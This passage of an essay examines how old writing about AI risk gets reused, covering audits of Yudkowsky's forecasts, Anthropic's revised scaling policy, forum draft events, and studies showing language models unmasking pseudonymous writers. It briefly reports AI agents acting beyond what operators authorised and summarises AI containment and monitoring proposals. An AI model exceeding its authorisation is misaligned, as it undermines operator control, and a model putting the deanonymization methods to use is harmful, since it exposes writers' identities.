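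The closest thing to an answer to Garfinkel was a passage in a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky had published in December 2021. In it, he discusses "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He accepts that someone might find this relevant, but points out that almost nobody at the time attached probabilities to forecasts. He also credits his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong" in a way he could notice, when a more dignified writer might have given a range too wide to be wrong. The answer is only partial, because it doesn't explain how the error affected Yudkowsky's confidence about AI. But it suggests that fear of later use can do another kind of harm, since authors who want to avoid embarrassment may still publish, but in a form that nobody can check.

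The archive also let readers check Garfinkel. The commenter who had complained about school essays went back to the 2001 forecast and found that Garfinkel's quotation stopped just before a sentence calling the date "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The omission matters because Garfinkel had used the forecast as an example of overconfidence. The forecast was still wrong, since even 2020 passed without such an AI, but it is a smaller fault to be wrong about a stated guess than about a confident prediction.

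Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to the whole method. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people without such a list of errors had never made any big claims. Audits like Garfinkel's would therefore favour people who say little, or who adjust their estimates towards everyone else's before stating them. If readers then defer to people who are themselves deferring to others, the few who think for themselves in public lose influence.

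Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an unusually original thinker and whether readers should trust their probabilities are separate questions. Another commenter explained why the probabilities matter to donors. Preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity does little good if AI kills everyone anyway, so a donor who puts the chance of AI doing so at 50% should halve the value of pandemic prevention, while one who puts it at 99.99% should divide that value by 10,000. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give a lot of weight to his general view of the problem.

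In a follow-up comment, Garfinkel accepted several of the criticisms. He said the post hadn't properly supported its main claim about deference, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples. Some years earlier, he had read a lot of old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions and formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record. For the post, he had picked the examples that first came to mind. He also said he would add caveats to one of the later examples or leave it out. But he still thought that people should discuss the track records of influential thinkers in public, and that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

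A reader then pointed out that only two of the examples provided much evidence, and both came from the same very early stage of Yudkowsky's career. This seems right. Two errors made about two years apart are reasonable evidence of how he made forecasts at the time, but weak evidence of how he makes them now.

### Why counting errors favours people who say little

To illustrate Ngo's objection, suppose one researcher makes 100 checkable claims and is right about 70, while another makes five and is right about three.

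| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 5 |
| Right | 70 | 3 |
| Share right | 70% | 60% |
| Errors a critic can quote | 30 | 2 |
| Plausible range for true accuracy | 60% to 79% | 15% to 95% |

The first researcher is right more often, but a critic could fill several posts with their errors and find only two to quote from the second. Readers may see the second researcher as more reliable when they know much less about that person.

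A quoted error is also weaker evidence if the critic went looking for it. Suppose overconfident forecasters get 60% of their claims wrong and sound ones 30%, and a reader thinks a certain forecaster is equally likely to be either. If the reader checks one claim at random and it is wrong, the chance that the forecaster is overconfident rises from 50% to 67%. But if a critic searches through 20 claims and shows the reader one that is wrong, the chance stays almost exactly at 50%, because either kind of forecaster would nearly always have made at least one error in 20 claims.

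Garfinkel's two clearest examples are stronger evidence than this, because few people in their early twenties predict imminent extinction and found an organisation to prevent it. But we can't tell how much stronger without knowing what a similar search would find in other people's early writing. The commenter who compared the essay to schoolwork was confident they could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism.

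A fair audit would therefore start from all of a person's checkable claims, or a random sample of them. It would need to include how confident the author was in each claim and when it was made, so that readers could judge it by what people knew at the time. If the researcher with 30 errors in 100 claims had called each one "70% likely", readers should expect 30 errors, but only five if each had been called "95% likely".

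The audit would also need a comparison with other people who faced the same questions. Being right about 70 of the 100 claims is impressive if well-informed colleagues would have been right about 40, but poor if they would have been right about 90. The 2008 debate allows a small comparison, with mixed results. Garfinkel thought Hanson's side fitted later progress better on the role of computing power and data. But he noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end, and that Yudkowsky's views had been more reasonable on some other points.

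All this takes a lot of work, and while the archive makes fair audits possible, it makes unfair ones much easier. Garfinkel said he had not wanted to spend the time on a thorough review, and few critics are likely to be more patient.

### OpenAI's earlier statements

Critics also use old texts to check AI companies' later statements. In 2025, OpenAI published a page called "How we think about safety and alignment". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, part of a series in which staff speak only for themselves, compares the page with earlier writing by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

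Readers can compare OpenAI's statements about supervising AI. OpenAI cited its June 2022 research, which used AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in AI-written summaries, as an example of a safety method that improves as AI does. A year after that research, OpenAI announced that its current alignment techniques relied on human supervision and "will not scale to superintelligence".

The 2025 page proposed measures such as remote monitoring and secure containment for powerful AI systems. Altman had considered similar measures in a 2015 blog post, including keeping development on computers with no outside connection, but he was not very optimistic that they would prevent anything except accidental errors.

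The old statements show that OpenAI and its chief executive knew about both problems, so it is reasonable to ask why the company left them off a page meant to explain its thinking. If it no longer has these concerns, it could explain why. Neither comparison proves that OpenAI is wrong now. The 2023 statement was about the techniques of the time, and AI-written critiques are an attempt to get around the limit it described. Altman's post was one person's guess, written before OpenAI existed.

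### Anthropic's promise to pause

A bigger dispute began when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

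Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't regard as hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had not clearly shown when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in regulation. Third, some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The Center for AI Safety was unconvinced. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious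 circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several old forum comments that bear on whether Anthropic had broken a promise. In one exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints lazy. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, quoted this in 2026 as evidence that staff had presented the policy as a firm promise.

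Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, also thought Habryka had taken the comment out of context. But Thomas accepted that many staff, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be and deserved criticism for it.

Habryka also said that Anthropic employees had told him in person, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company to its promises. Outsiders have to take his word for this, but they can read Hubinger's comments and judge for themselves what he meant.

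The old policies also contain evidence in Anthropic's favour. Under version 2, Anthropic might lower its own protections if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Quoting only the promise to pause would therefore be misleading. Mowshowitz includes the exception, but argues that the new policy goes well beyond it because Anthropic is now willing to reach those thresholds first.

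Anthropic makes these comparisons easier by keeping earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on its website, several of them with a marked-up copy that shows what changed. The policy's changelog covers nine versions up to July 2026. Version 3.0, which made the biggest change, is listed without a marked-up copy, so readers have to compare the documents themselves.

Lists of broken promises can mislead in the same way as lists of failed forecasts. After the change, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had broken every promise but one to do something safe and expensive later. But Anthropic had put stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse into effect in May 2025, as its policy required. Habryka doubts that these would delay a serious attacker for more than about ten hours. A full count should include the promises that companies kept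 and measure how much those promises achieved.

### Should readers treat commitments and conjectures alike?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks people judge changes like this too harshly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he always saw the first policy as something to improve on. He warns against making people afraid to make mistakes, admit them or change things that aren't working. He argues that critics should ask whether the new policy is better, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong.

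This is good advice for judging speculative ideas, but it is less convincing for commitments. Readers can examine the reasons behind a published conjecture, but a commitment is meant to let others plan around what someone will do.

Suppose keeping a promise to pause would cost a company 100, and breaking it would cost 30 in lost trust. A company that cares only about these costs will break the promise, and anyone who foresees this has no reason to rely on it. The promise becomes believable only when breaking it costs more than keeping it. Mowshowitz similarly writes that people's anger was the enforcement mechanism. If everyone forgave broken commitments as easily as failed conjectures, commitments would be worth very little.

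Conjectures differ from commitments because an author can't make a conjecture come true by trying harder. Criticism may make the author more careful next time, but a heavy penalty also gives them a reason to keep the next idea private. A fair reader would ask whether the reasoning made sense given what people knew at the time, and whether the author was open about their uncertainty. For a commitment, the main questions are whether the author kept it and, if not, how much warning they gave the people relying on it.

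Some people seem to have relied on Anthropic's policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, wrote that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but said it was meant to make regulation more likely.

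Habryka's view seems the most reasonable. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Announcing the change early should reduce the penalty, because it gives others time to adjust. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for this.

The same issue came up earlier, when *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in an AI newsletter, accused the company of releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the commitment or only changed it first. Changing a rule openly is better than ignoring it, but someone who took a job because of the original rule may not see much difference.

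Some statements are partly conjecture and partly commitment. In its 2001 forecast, Yudkowsky's institute said that the date depended heavily on funding, so the forecast may also have encouraged people to donate. A donor who relied on it would have more reason to complain than a reader who found it interesting. Anthropic's new safety goals are another mixed case. When Thomas said the company was "committed" to part of the new policy, Habryka objected and suggested "intending" instead. Like an epistemic status, the choice of word affects how much readers rely on what follows.

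### Credit, errors and abandoned ideas

Readers also use the archive to find out who had an idea first. Below the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, a commenter recalled Yudkowsky making predictions of this kind in a long conversation with Anthropic staff at a 2024 event. Another replied that most people couldn't change their minds much because of a prediction made only in private, and mentioned hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Researchers who keep their ideas private for fear of later use avoid blame, but they also lose credit for their good ideas.

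Readers can also use dates to check whether someone has been given too much credit. In the argument over Garfinkel's post, one commenter guessed that effective altruists would have no culture of forecasting without Yudkowsky. Another pointed out that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and prediction markets in 1996, long before Yudkowsky's best-known essays. The first commenter looked through discussions from the late 1990s and accepted that the claim had been too strong.

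Old exchanges can also help readers trace a mistake to its source. In 2006, sixteen years before Garfinkel's post, Yudkowsky was drafting a book chapter that cited a 2001 article by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular type of neural network. Readers who come across the criticism can also find Hibbard's reply, which is still online.

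The archive is less helpful for learning why people gave up on an idea, because authors often don't explain. Garfinkel suspected that one of Yudkowsky's early designs for an AI smarter than humans had not held up well, partly because he knew of no promising later work that built on it. But an idea can also disappear because its author got busy or nobody read it. Karnofsky, who at first publicly dismissed AI risk, did explain his change of mind in an analysis of why he had been dismissive and what he had learned. Garfinkel suggested that readers could count this in favour of Karnofsky's future judgement.

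## Which ways of publishing lower the author's risk, and what do they cost in accountability?

To check an old claim, a reader has to find it, know who made it and see what else the author said at the time. Most of the ways authors protect themselves prevent at least one of these steps, though a few barely hinder readers.

In the author's sum, a publishing practice can lower *w* (the loss from being wrong), *d* (the chance of later use) or *L* (the loss if that happens). Almost nobody has tested whether any practice leads people to publish ideas they would otherwise have kept private, so most of the evidence is about how well each practice protects the author.

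### Labels, corrections and deletion

An epistemic status mainly lowers *w*, because peers expect less from a post labelled as an hour's work. It protects much less against later use by critics, who can leave it out, as Garfinkel left out a caveat when quoting Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast. Authors can make their doubt harder to omit by putting it inside the claim. "I'd put 20% on this method working" is difficult to quote without the 20%, and it gives readers a number to check later. A label of only "very speculative" can instead reduce accountability, because an author who puts it on every post can use it to excuse any failure.

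Quick takes also lower *w*, but not *d*, since they stay searchable. Readers get fewer steps of the argument to examine.

A dated correction keeps the old text and adds a note about what the author now thinks. This should lower *L*, because anyone who follows a hostile quotation to its source will find the author's answer there. The studies of failed findings and retractions suggest that people respect scientists who acknowledge a mistake, and the same may be true of forum authors. Readers lose nothing and can see what changed the author's mind.

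Readers learn more from a correction when the author explains the mistake. Yudkowsky disavowed his early writing as a whole without explaining what went wrong with his forecasts. A correction also gives the author little protection from critics who object to the kind of person who would have had the idea.

Deleting a post lowers *d* only when people don't look hard for it. An employer who searches for a candidate's name may miss it, but anyone with a copy can still quote it, as people did with Roko's post. Deletion also doesn't remove what existing AI models have learned from the post, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*.

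Deletion also harms readers more than the other practices do. They lose the claim, any correction, and perhaps the comments that answered it, while a critic with a copy still has the damaging sentence. Readers who learn that the author removed something may assume it was worse than it was.

### Draft Amnesty on the EA Forum

In 2022 the EA Forum held a day on which users could publish unfinished posts, labelled so that readers knew what to expect. The forum extended the event to a week in March 2024 and repeated it in February and October 2025 and in February 2026. The latest announcement, *Draft Amnesty* (2026), offers authors "reputational cover". Readers who only want polished posts can hide the drafts. The organiser also told a user that he was less likely to demote a low-quality post if it was part of the event.

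The tag page for EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty Week (2025)* lists 52 posts besides the organiser's own threads. Twelve scored more than 50 karma, and the highest-scoring, about deferring to funders, reached 270. Only about five concerned AI, and none scored above 25. At least two of the 52 came from pseudonymous accounts, so the amnesty did not reassure everyone.

Toby Tremlett, the organiser, reports in *All Forum events I've been involved in retrospective* that the drafts attracted 10.8% of forum engagement during the 2024 week and 13.2% during the 2025 week. He had expected to have to persuade people to post, but most posts arrived without any particular prompting from him. The event also took few resources to run.

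These figures show that people will use an amnesty, but not how many of the posts would have appeared anyway, a few weeks earlier or later. But Tremlett published an essay of his own during an earlier event after working on it for months, and he says he wouldn't have posted it without the nudge.

Draft Amnesty protects authors mostly from their peers, in the week of posting. A stranger who finds the text in ten years may not know what Draft Amnesty was, and has no reason to honour it. Readers lose little, though authors can choose a disclaimer that criticism of the argument "won't be as useful at this time". An author who picks it is asking readers to wait before holding the author accountable, and they can still object later because the post stays up.

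### Fewer readers, or later ones

Sharing an idea only with colleagues greatly lowers *d*, although a leak or lawsuit can undo this, as happened with Anthropic's product vision slide. Otherwise, outsiders never see the idea. Colleagues can correct it, but they may all have read the same things. Transformer reports a complaint from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, often ignore mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Reinvention is even more likely in a private group, because nobody outside can tell its members that the work already exists.

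Delaying publication lowers an author's risk only modestly. If the chance of a paper being used against its author is 2% a year, an author with 20 years of career left faces a 33% chance by publishing now. Waiting five years lowers that to 26%, because only 15 years of exposure remain. The author gets no comments during the delay, and a proposal about the AI models of 2026 may interest nobody in 2031. Waiting makes more sense for someone who expects to have a secure job by then, or whose idea is dangerous only because of a current political fight. Delay doesn't remove the fear either, since newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee asked fewer questions even though transcripts of their meetings were released five years later.

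### Employers' notices and peer review

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI started a blog called Intelligence Age for its Strategic Futures team. The first post, Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), begins with a notice that it reflects its author's views and not necessarily those of other employees or the company. Later posts will generally work the same way.

A notice like this mostly protects the employer. It may help authors indirectly, because a company has less reason to block a post that doesn't represent its views. Ball was fairly frank about OpenAI's failure in the Hugging Face incident. He used the incident as evidence that AI agents can act in ways their operators did not authorise. But he heads the team, so his freedom is weak evidence of what a junior colleague could publish.

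The notice does little to stop people from later using the text against its author, and may make that easier by stating exactly whose idea it was. It may not protect the employer either. When Axios reported that some Anthropic employees favoured handing authority to AI, the story became about the company and its chief executive. Readers also can't hold OpenAI to anything on the blog. That is reasonable for a conjecture, but a company that announced its safety plans on such a blog could take credit for them without committing to them.

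Peer review protects authors differently, because someone else has examined the idea and thought it worth publishing. The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers and name them. Each accepted paper will come with a guide by its reviewers, saying who should read it and describing its contributions and weaknesses. The guide works like an epistemic status written by someone other than the author, so it should lower *w*, and perhaps *L*. The journal does not plan to publish the full review discussion, so authors won't have every harsh remark permanently attached to their paper, but readers won't see the objections that the guide leaves out.

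The journal's founders announced it in early 2026, with funding for a year and an advisory board that included Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute. They expected to open submissions no earlier than April and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. They also promised to keep accepted papers online even if the journal failed.

The journal may be least useful for the most speculative work. It is starting with theory and is meant for papers that deserve closer assessment than a blog post gets. When a reader asked whether it would take philosophy that wasn't yet clear even to its author, one of the organisers was sympathetic but answered that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal's reputation.

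### Pseudonyms

A pseudonym hides the author's identity while the idea stays public, which lowers *d* as long as nobody works out who wrote it. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, founded by the philosophers Jeff McMahan, Francesca Minerva and Peter Singer, lets authors publish peer-reviewed papers this way. Three of the ten articles in its first issue, in 2021, had pseudonymous authors. Most contributors were willing to use their real names even there, but the option clearly mattered to some.

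The longer an author keeps a pseudonym, the more accountable they are. Someone who posts under one invented name for ten years builds up a track record that readers can check, although readers can't tell whether the author works for a company the posts criticise. An account created for a single post has no track record. Peer reviewers can partly make up for this by vouching for the argument.

Unmasking a pseudonymous writer used to take a skilled person hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that AI models can now do much of this work cheaply. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the directly identifying details, and had AI agents try to work out who the users were. The agents correctly identified 226 (67%) and named 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

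People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, so this success rate probably overstates how often careful pseudonymous writers would be identified. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect false accusations to be about as rare in real use as in their test. Even if they are right, about one in ten of the people named would be the wrong person.

Another of their tests is closer to the situation of someone with an abandoned account. They split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and asked the models to match each user's two sets among 10,000 candidates. The models matched about a third of users, with only one match in a hundred wrong, while an older statistical method matched almost nobody.

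The risk also grows as people reveal more. In a test on film discussions, the models matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A persistent pseudonym therefore becomes more useful to readers as its owner posts more, but the added detail also makes the owner easier to identify.

Desai and colleagues gave models a single text, with no web access or list of possible authors, and asked who wrote it. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model cannot have memorised them. On recent Reddit comments, it gave the right username 31% of the time. A username is not a legal name, but many people's accounts reveal who they are.

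Accuracy varied widely around the average. The model named the right user for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that part of Reddit over the past year, and for 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. Desai and colleagues think the main reason is how much of a person's writing the model saw in training.

Individual writers have reported similar results. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column and from a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends who had published little under their own names, though for one it guessed two other members of the same chat group. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes a replication with a passage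 from a 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data. A commenter on *Claude knows who you are* reports that the same model identified a LessWrong writer from part of a post but not from much shorter extracts.

Justis Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. The results partly support him, because writers with little public text mostly went unidentified. But a writer doesn't have to be famous to be identified. More than 3,000 people wrote the conference reviews, and few of them can be famous outside their field. An alignment researcher who has posted under their own name for years and sometimes writes an anonymous criticism is more like those reviewers than like Piper's friends.

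This changes the value of a pseudonym. In the earlier example, a signed post had a sum of −0.2 for an author with 20 years of career left. Suppose a pseudonym removes both the credit for being right and the loss for being wrong, but keeps the immediate benefit of 2. Suppose also that a critic who finds the post has a fixed probability of identifying its author.

| How the author publishes | Chance of later use over 20 years | Author's sum |
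|---|---|---|
| Under their own name | 33% | −0.2 |
| Pseudonym that no critic can break | 0% | +2.0 |
| Pseudonym that 31% of critics can break | about 12% | +0.8 |
| Pseudonym that 69% of critics can break | about 24% | −0.4 |

The 31% and 69% come from the Reddit tests and are only illustrative. In the last row, the author would be slightly better off signing their name, because the pseudonym deprives them of credit and no longer hides them well enough.

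Pseudonyms therefore work best for people who have published little, who are often junior and have the most to lose. But the protection may not last, because a student who posts under a pseudonym in 2026 and then publishes 200 signed posts may be giving future models enough text to link the two. People who posted under pseudonyms years ago are in a worse position, since they chose to do so when unmasking was hard and can't undo that now. Six-year-old text, like the conference reviews, is clearly not safe.

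Rewriting a text with AI only partly hides who wrote it. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of Reddit comments, another model's success rate at identifying the writers fell from about 17% to 10%. For a set of private peer reviews, it fell further, from around 41% to 15%. Changing the style can't do much to hide opinions and interests that only one person is known to have.

Models can also imitate the people they recognise. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 166 users it recognised well. For 45% of those users, the same model later attributed at least one of the fakes to the real user. A report that an AI has identified the author of an old post is therefore a lead that still needs checking, because researchers could otherwise suffer for texts they never wrote.

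### Speaking plainly under one's own name

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 bestseller, thinks people who worry about AI should show more courage and do less to protect themselves. In a June 2025 LessWrong post, he argued that if researchers sound ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, their listeners will find the belief shameful too. He described a dinner at which guests mentioned only modest worries to an elected official, such as AI helping Iran to produce nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping humanity out, possibly starting within three years.

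In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argued that employees of AI companies who would prefer a ban on building artificial general intelligence should say so publicly. In the comments, someone who appears to be Soares wrote that several elected officials had noticed that people at the companies don't ask governments to stop everyone, and had taken this as a sign that those people aren't really worried. The commenter thought that if even 12 respected people inside one company spoke up, it could be easier for others to do the same.

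A researcher at Google DeepMind, who opposed a ban as a policy goal, disagreed. He expected such a statement either to go unnoticed or to reduce the speaker's influence inside the company. He thought a company would probably respond to one podcast remark by no longer letting the employee give interviews, rather than by dismissing them, but might dismiss them if they continued against instructions. An Anthropic employee who favoured a worldwide moratorium reported saying so regularly inside the company with few social consequences, but did not expect this to be true elsewhere. OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October 2026 have probably made the consequences of speaking out there harder to predict.

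Soares's evidence is anecdotal, and people who were put off by plain speaking had less reason to tell him. The response in Congress to Jacob Coxon's resignation post is stronger evidence, but Coxon had already left his job, and the same post set off the backlash against other people in the field.

His advice also fits some texts better than others, because it is meant for people who already hold a belief and are hiding it. Someone with a half-worked-out way of overseeing AI systems has no firm belief to reveal and can simply say they don't know whether it works. Signing that statement still takes some courage, but it is much the same as writing an honest epistemic status.

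Courage is riskier for junior people. Soares leads an institute that exists because of the belief he wants others to state, so his own *L* is small. Someone on a one-year grant can't count on an employer's support or on finding another job. The commenter who appears to be Soares partly acknowledged this, agreeing that a low-profile researcher at a company would probably do more good by trying to change opinion inside it than by making a public statement.

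Each researcher's risk could fall if more of them speak out. If critics have time to attack ten people a year and choose at random, each of 20 outspoken researchers has a 50% chance of being a target, but each of 1,000 has only a 1% chance. In practice, critics prefer people who are prominent or easy to quote, and more critics may join in as the group grows. A large group doesn't reassure everyone either, since many people who signed the Pacing the Frontier statement withheld their names.

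Speaking plainly costs readers nothing in accountability, which makes it the reverse of deletion. Most other practices fall somewhere between the two.

| Practice | Protection for the author | Loss of accountability | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic status | some against peers, little against later use | none if specific, some if vague | weak |
| Quick take | some against peers | small | very weak |
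| Draft Amnesty | some against peers, for a while | small | participation figures, no comparison |
| Dated correction | some against both | none; readers gain | moderate, from other fields |
| Deletion | only against casual searches | large | a few cases |
| Private circulation | strong unless it leaks | large | indirect |
| Delayed release | modest | moderate, until release | moderate, from the Federal Reserve |
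| "Author's views only" notice | mostly for the employer | company not bound | very weak |
| Peer review | some against both | small | too early to tell |
| Pseudonym | good for people with little public writing, poor for prolific ones | moderate if persistent, large if used once | strong on unmasking, weak on ideas gained |
| Speaking plainly | little, unless many people do it | none | anecdotes |
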